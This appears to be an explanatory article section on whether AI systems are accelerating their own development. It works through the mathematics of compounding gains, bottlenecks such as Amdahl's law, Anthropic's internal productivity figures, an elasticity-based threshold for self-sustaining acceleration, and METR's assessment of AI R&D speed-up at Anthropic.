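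### How much each round has to yield

Suppose the first round of improvement adds 10 points to a system's score, and each later round adds r times as much as the round before. The total is

10 × (1 + r + r² + r³ + …)

If r is less than 1, this never exceeds 10/(1 − r).

| Each gain compared with the one before | Total after 5 rounds | Total after 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 19.4 | 19.98 | Never reaches 20 |
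| Nine-tenths as large | 41 | 65 | Never reaches 100 |
| Equal | 50 | 100 | Steady growth without limit |
| One and a half times as large | 132 | 1,133 | Faster and faster growth |

Every system in the table improves itself recursively if its gains help produce later ones, but only the last accelerates. When each round yields half the previous gain, the total stays under twice the first gain, however many rounds there are. The limit is higher when gains shrink more slowly. If each gain is a tenth smaller than the one before, the total approaches ten times the first gain.

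The table counts rounds rather than years. Suppose every round adds 10 points, but the first takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before. The second round ends after 18 months and the third after 21, and any number of rounds would fit into two years. No real process could keep this up, because training runs and experiments take time. But progress can still accelerate rapidly for a while if the rounds get shorter, even if each adds the same number of points.

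The value of r can also change as the system improves. The system might find a method that makes further improvements easier, or it might run out of easy ones. Good's word "unquestionably" is therefore too strong. He showed how an explosion could happen, but he didn't have the numbers needed to tell whether it would.

### Why a large improvement may have a small effect

In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported a small feedback loop in which its Gemini models helped speed up the training of their successors. Its coding agent AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to propose programs and automatic tests to choose among them. AlphaEvolve made one calculation used in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%.

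Those two percentages imply that the calculation took up about a twentieth of the training time, so even if AlphaEvolve had eliminated it, training would have been only about 5% shorter. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. Similarly, Claude writes so much code at Anthropic that human review has become a bottleneck.

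Cunningham and colleagues describe how an acceleration could end. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would make training about 1.8 times as efficient overall, and improving it further could never raise the figure above 2. They expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until something that AI can't yet improve holds it back.

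Improvements may also become harder to find. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times as fast, and that METR estimated the human work at roughly 16 hours for each 1% gained. Contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. When METR gave six AI models a version that people had already highly optimized, the models made only small contributions.

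Models get far more impressive results on Anthropic's own test of a similar skill. The company gives each new model code that trains a small network and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. That probably explains much of the difference from the speedrun results, and it suggests that a model can be superhuman at finding easy improvements without being able to find many hard ones.

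### Helping to build a successor

A Gödel machine rewrites its own program, while Anthropic and other companies use one model to help build the next. The model writes training code, runs experiments and analyses the results. A training run then produces a new set of weights and leaves the old model's weights unchanged.

Like the agents that edit their scaffolds, a model needs very little self-knowledge to improve a training program. It can do this without reading its own weights, much as an engineer can design a better calculator without studying their own brain. It doesn't need to pass the Turing test either, since a system that couldn't hold a conversation would still help if it wrote excellent training code.

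"Self-improvement" is a loose term here, because a line of models improves, together with the people and computers that produce them. This process still fits Good's argument better than a self-editing program does, because his ultraintelligent machine designs other machines. It also removes a limit on the hyperagents, which could rewrite their scaffold but always relied on the same model.

### What the laboratories report about themselves

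Most of the evidence about this loop comes from the companies running it. Anthropic published several measures of Claude's part in its work.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 | Counts code, not progress |
| Code merged per engineer per day | Roughly constant from 2021 to 2024 | 8 times the 2024 level in spring 2026 | Counts quantity, not quality |
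| Claude's proposed next step in research beat the researcher's | 51% in November 2025 | 64% in April 2026 | Researchers had gone off course in every case |

The last measure comes closest to testing the judgement that Anthropic thinks Claude still lacks. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, chose the better next step. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong move, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. So Claude can often spot a way out of a mistake, but it usually can't match a researcher who is doing well.

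In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

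The resulting speedup in research is harder to estimate. Anthropic says the eightfold increase in merged code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no other human did.

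Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. There are good reasons to distrust such answers. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it criticized the sample size and framing of another staff survey. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

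OpenAI's published figures are even harder to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues cite the company's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows that OpenAI finds the work worth paying for, but it measures the resources used for research, not the results, and the share could still be small after growing 100-fold. OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

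### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to turn such figures into an estimate of the loop's strength. They ask whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress if everything else, such as the number of researchers and the amount of computing power, stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. The loop has to satisfy a condition with three factors:

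(return to research) × (effect of AI ability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on AI ability) > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. If the product is less than 1, growth slows once the other inputs stop growing. If it equals 1, growth is exponential, and if it exceeds 1, growth accelerates.

They base the first factor on estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripled each year. (A company triples its algorithmic efficiency when it needs only a third of the computing power to train an equally able model.) Because the two grew at the same rate, the return is 1. They put the third factor at about 6.5, measuring ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. At that value, tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score.

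Nobody has measured the second factor properly, so they work out how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. Since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1, each additional point on the index would have to make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, for instance, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by at least 15%.

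The estimate of the actual gain per point starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If engineers now produce four times as much, as Anthropic's staff said, each point has added about 9%, because 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. A gain of 15% per point would have required a ninefold increase.

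The loop therefore falls short of the threshold even on a generous estimate of the benefit. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and research requires more than people's labour. The calculation is also rough because the staff were describing Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the most recent points may have been worth much more than the first. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to rise as models improve. Their calculation also leaves out financial feedback, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. Whitfill and Cunningham say in their note that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

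### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI plausibly the cause. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. It then let METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks, interview staff and see test scores for unreleased models.

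METR published its conclusions on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, which is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025 and reports that METR thinks the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

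METR's central estimate is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. Researchers told METR that the help comes mainly from models working as assistants, although there were signs that models' independent contributions would soon matter more. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by August Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year.

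Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that describing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. That is a sensible reason, but the redactions mean the public has to rely on METR's judgement for the claim that matters most. Some of the unredacted evidence is weak. In informal polls, staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, and METR gave these answers very little weight.

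The claim about pace is easier to examine. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Rodriguez reports METR's suggestions that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or that its models may have been less closely tuned to the tests. If Anthropic was catching up, some of its acceleration would end once it had caught up.

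The philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at 1.4 times, by a different method. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, and a larger run tends to bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump makes the remaining trend less steep. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main part that Anthropic did not redact. This is a fair description of METR's reasoning, but it doesn't answer Ord's point about the scores.

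The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models' scores alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. He argues that newer, unreleased models rule this out because their scores continue along the steeper line. However, there are only three of these models, and they finished training within a few months of each other.

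A faster pace can also come from a new technique. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration in three of four measures of ability. Epoch attributed it to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. People could have developed that technique without help from AI. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played the larger part in late 2025. A hiring spree or a research breakthrough might have started the present acceleration, but METR doubts that either could explain why it has lasted.

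Even the low estimates imply that Anthropic is progressing faster than before, and AI probably explains a good part of the change. It is less certain whether the pace has doubled. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. In a filing for its stock market launch that week, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said in its latest filing that it has now met it.

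### One doubling or many

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In Rodriguez's description of the same possibility, two years of progress takes one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks.

A single doubling is weak evidence for such a series. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and now stays constant, in three years the company will make six years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the pace doubles again in each of the next two years, the company will make 14 years' worth in the same period. Both possibilities look the same at the end of the first year, which is about as far as METR's data go. Estimates of the speed-up rose over the autumn, from at least 1.5 times to 1.7 and then 1.9, as Anthropic and METR added newer models. That could mean the pace was still increasing, but the uncertainty in each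 estimate is larger than the differences between them.

METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that seemed likely to stop further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its view changed several times during the assessment. Infobae notes METR's warning that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement. But automating more kinds of research task could speed up progress further.

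METR's result is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that the loop can't yet sustain itself. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the acceleration, but that computing power was still growing. AI may have doubled the pace of progress, but the pace might still fall if the supply of chips stopped growing.
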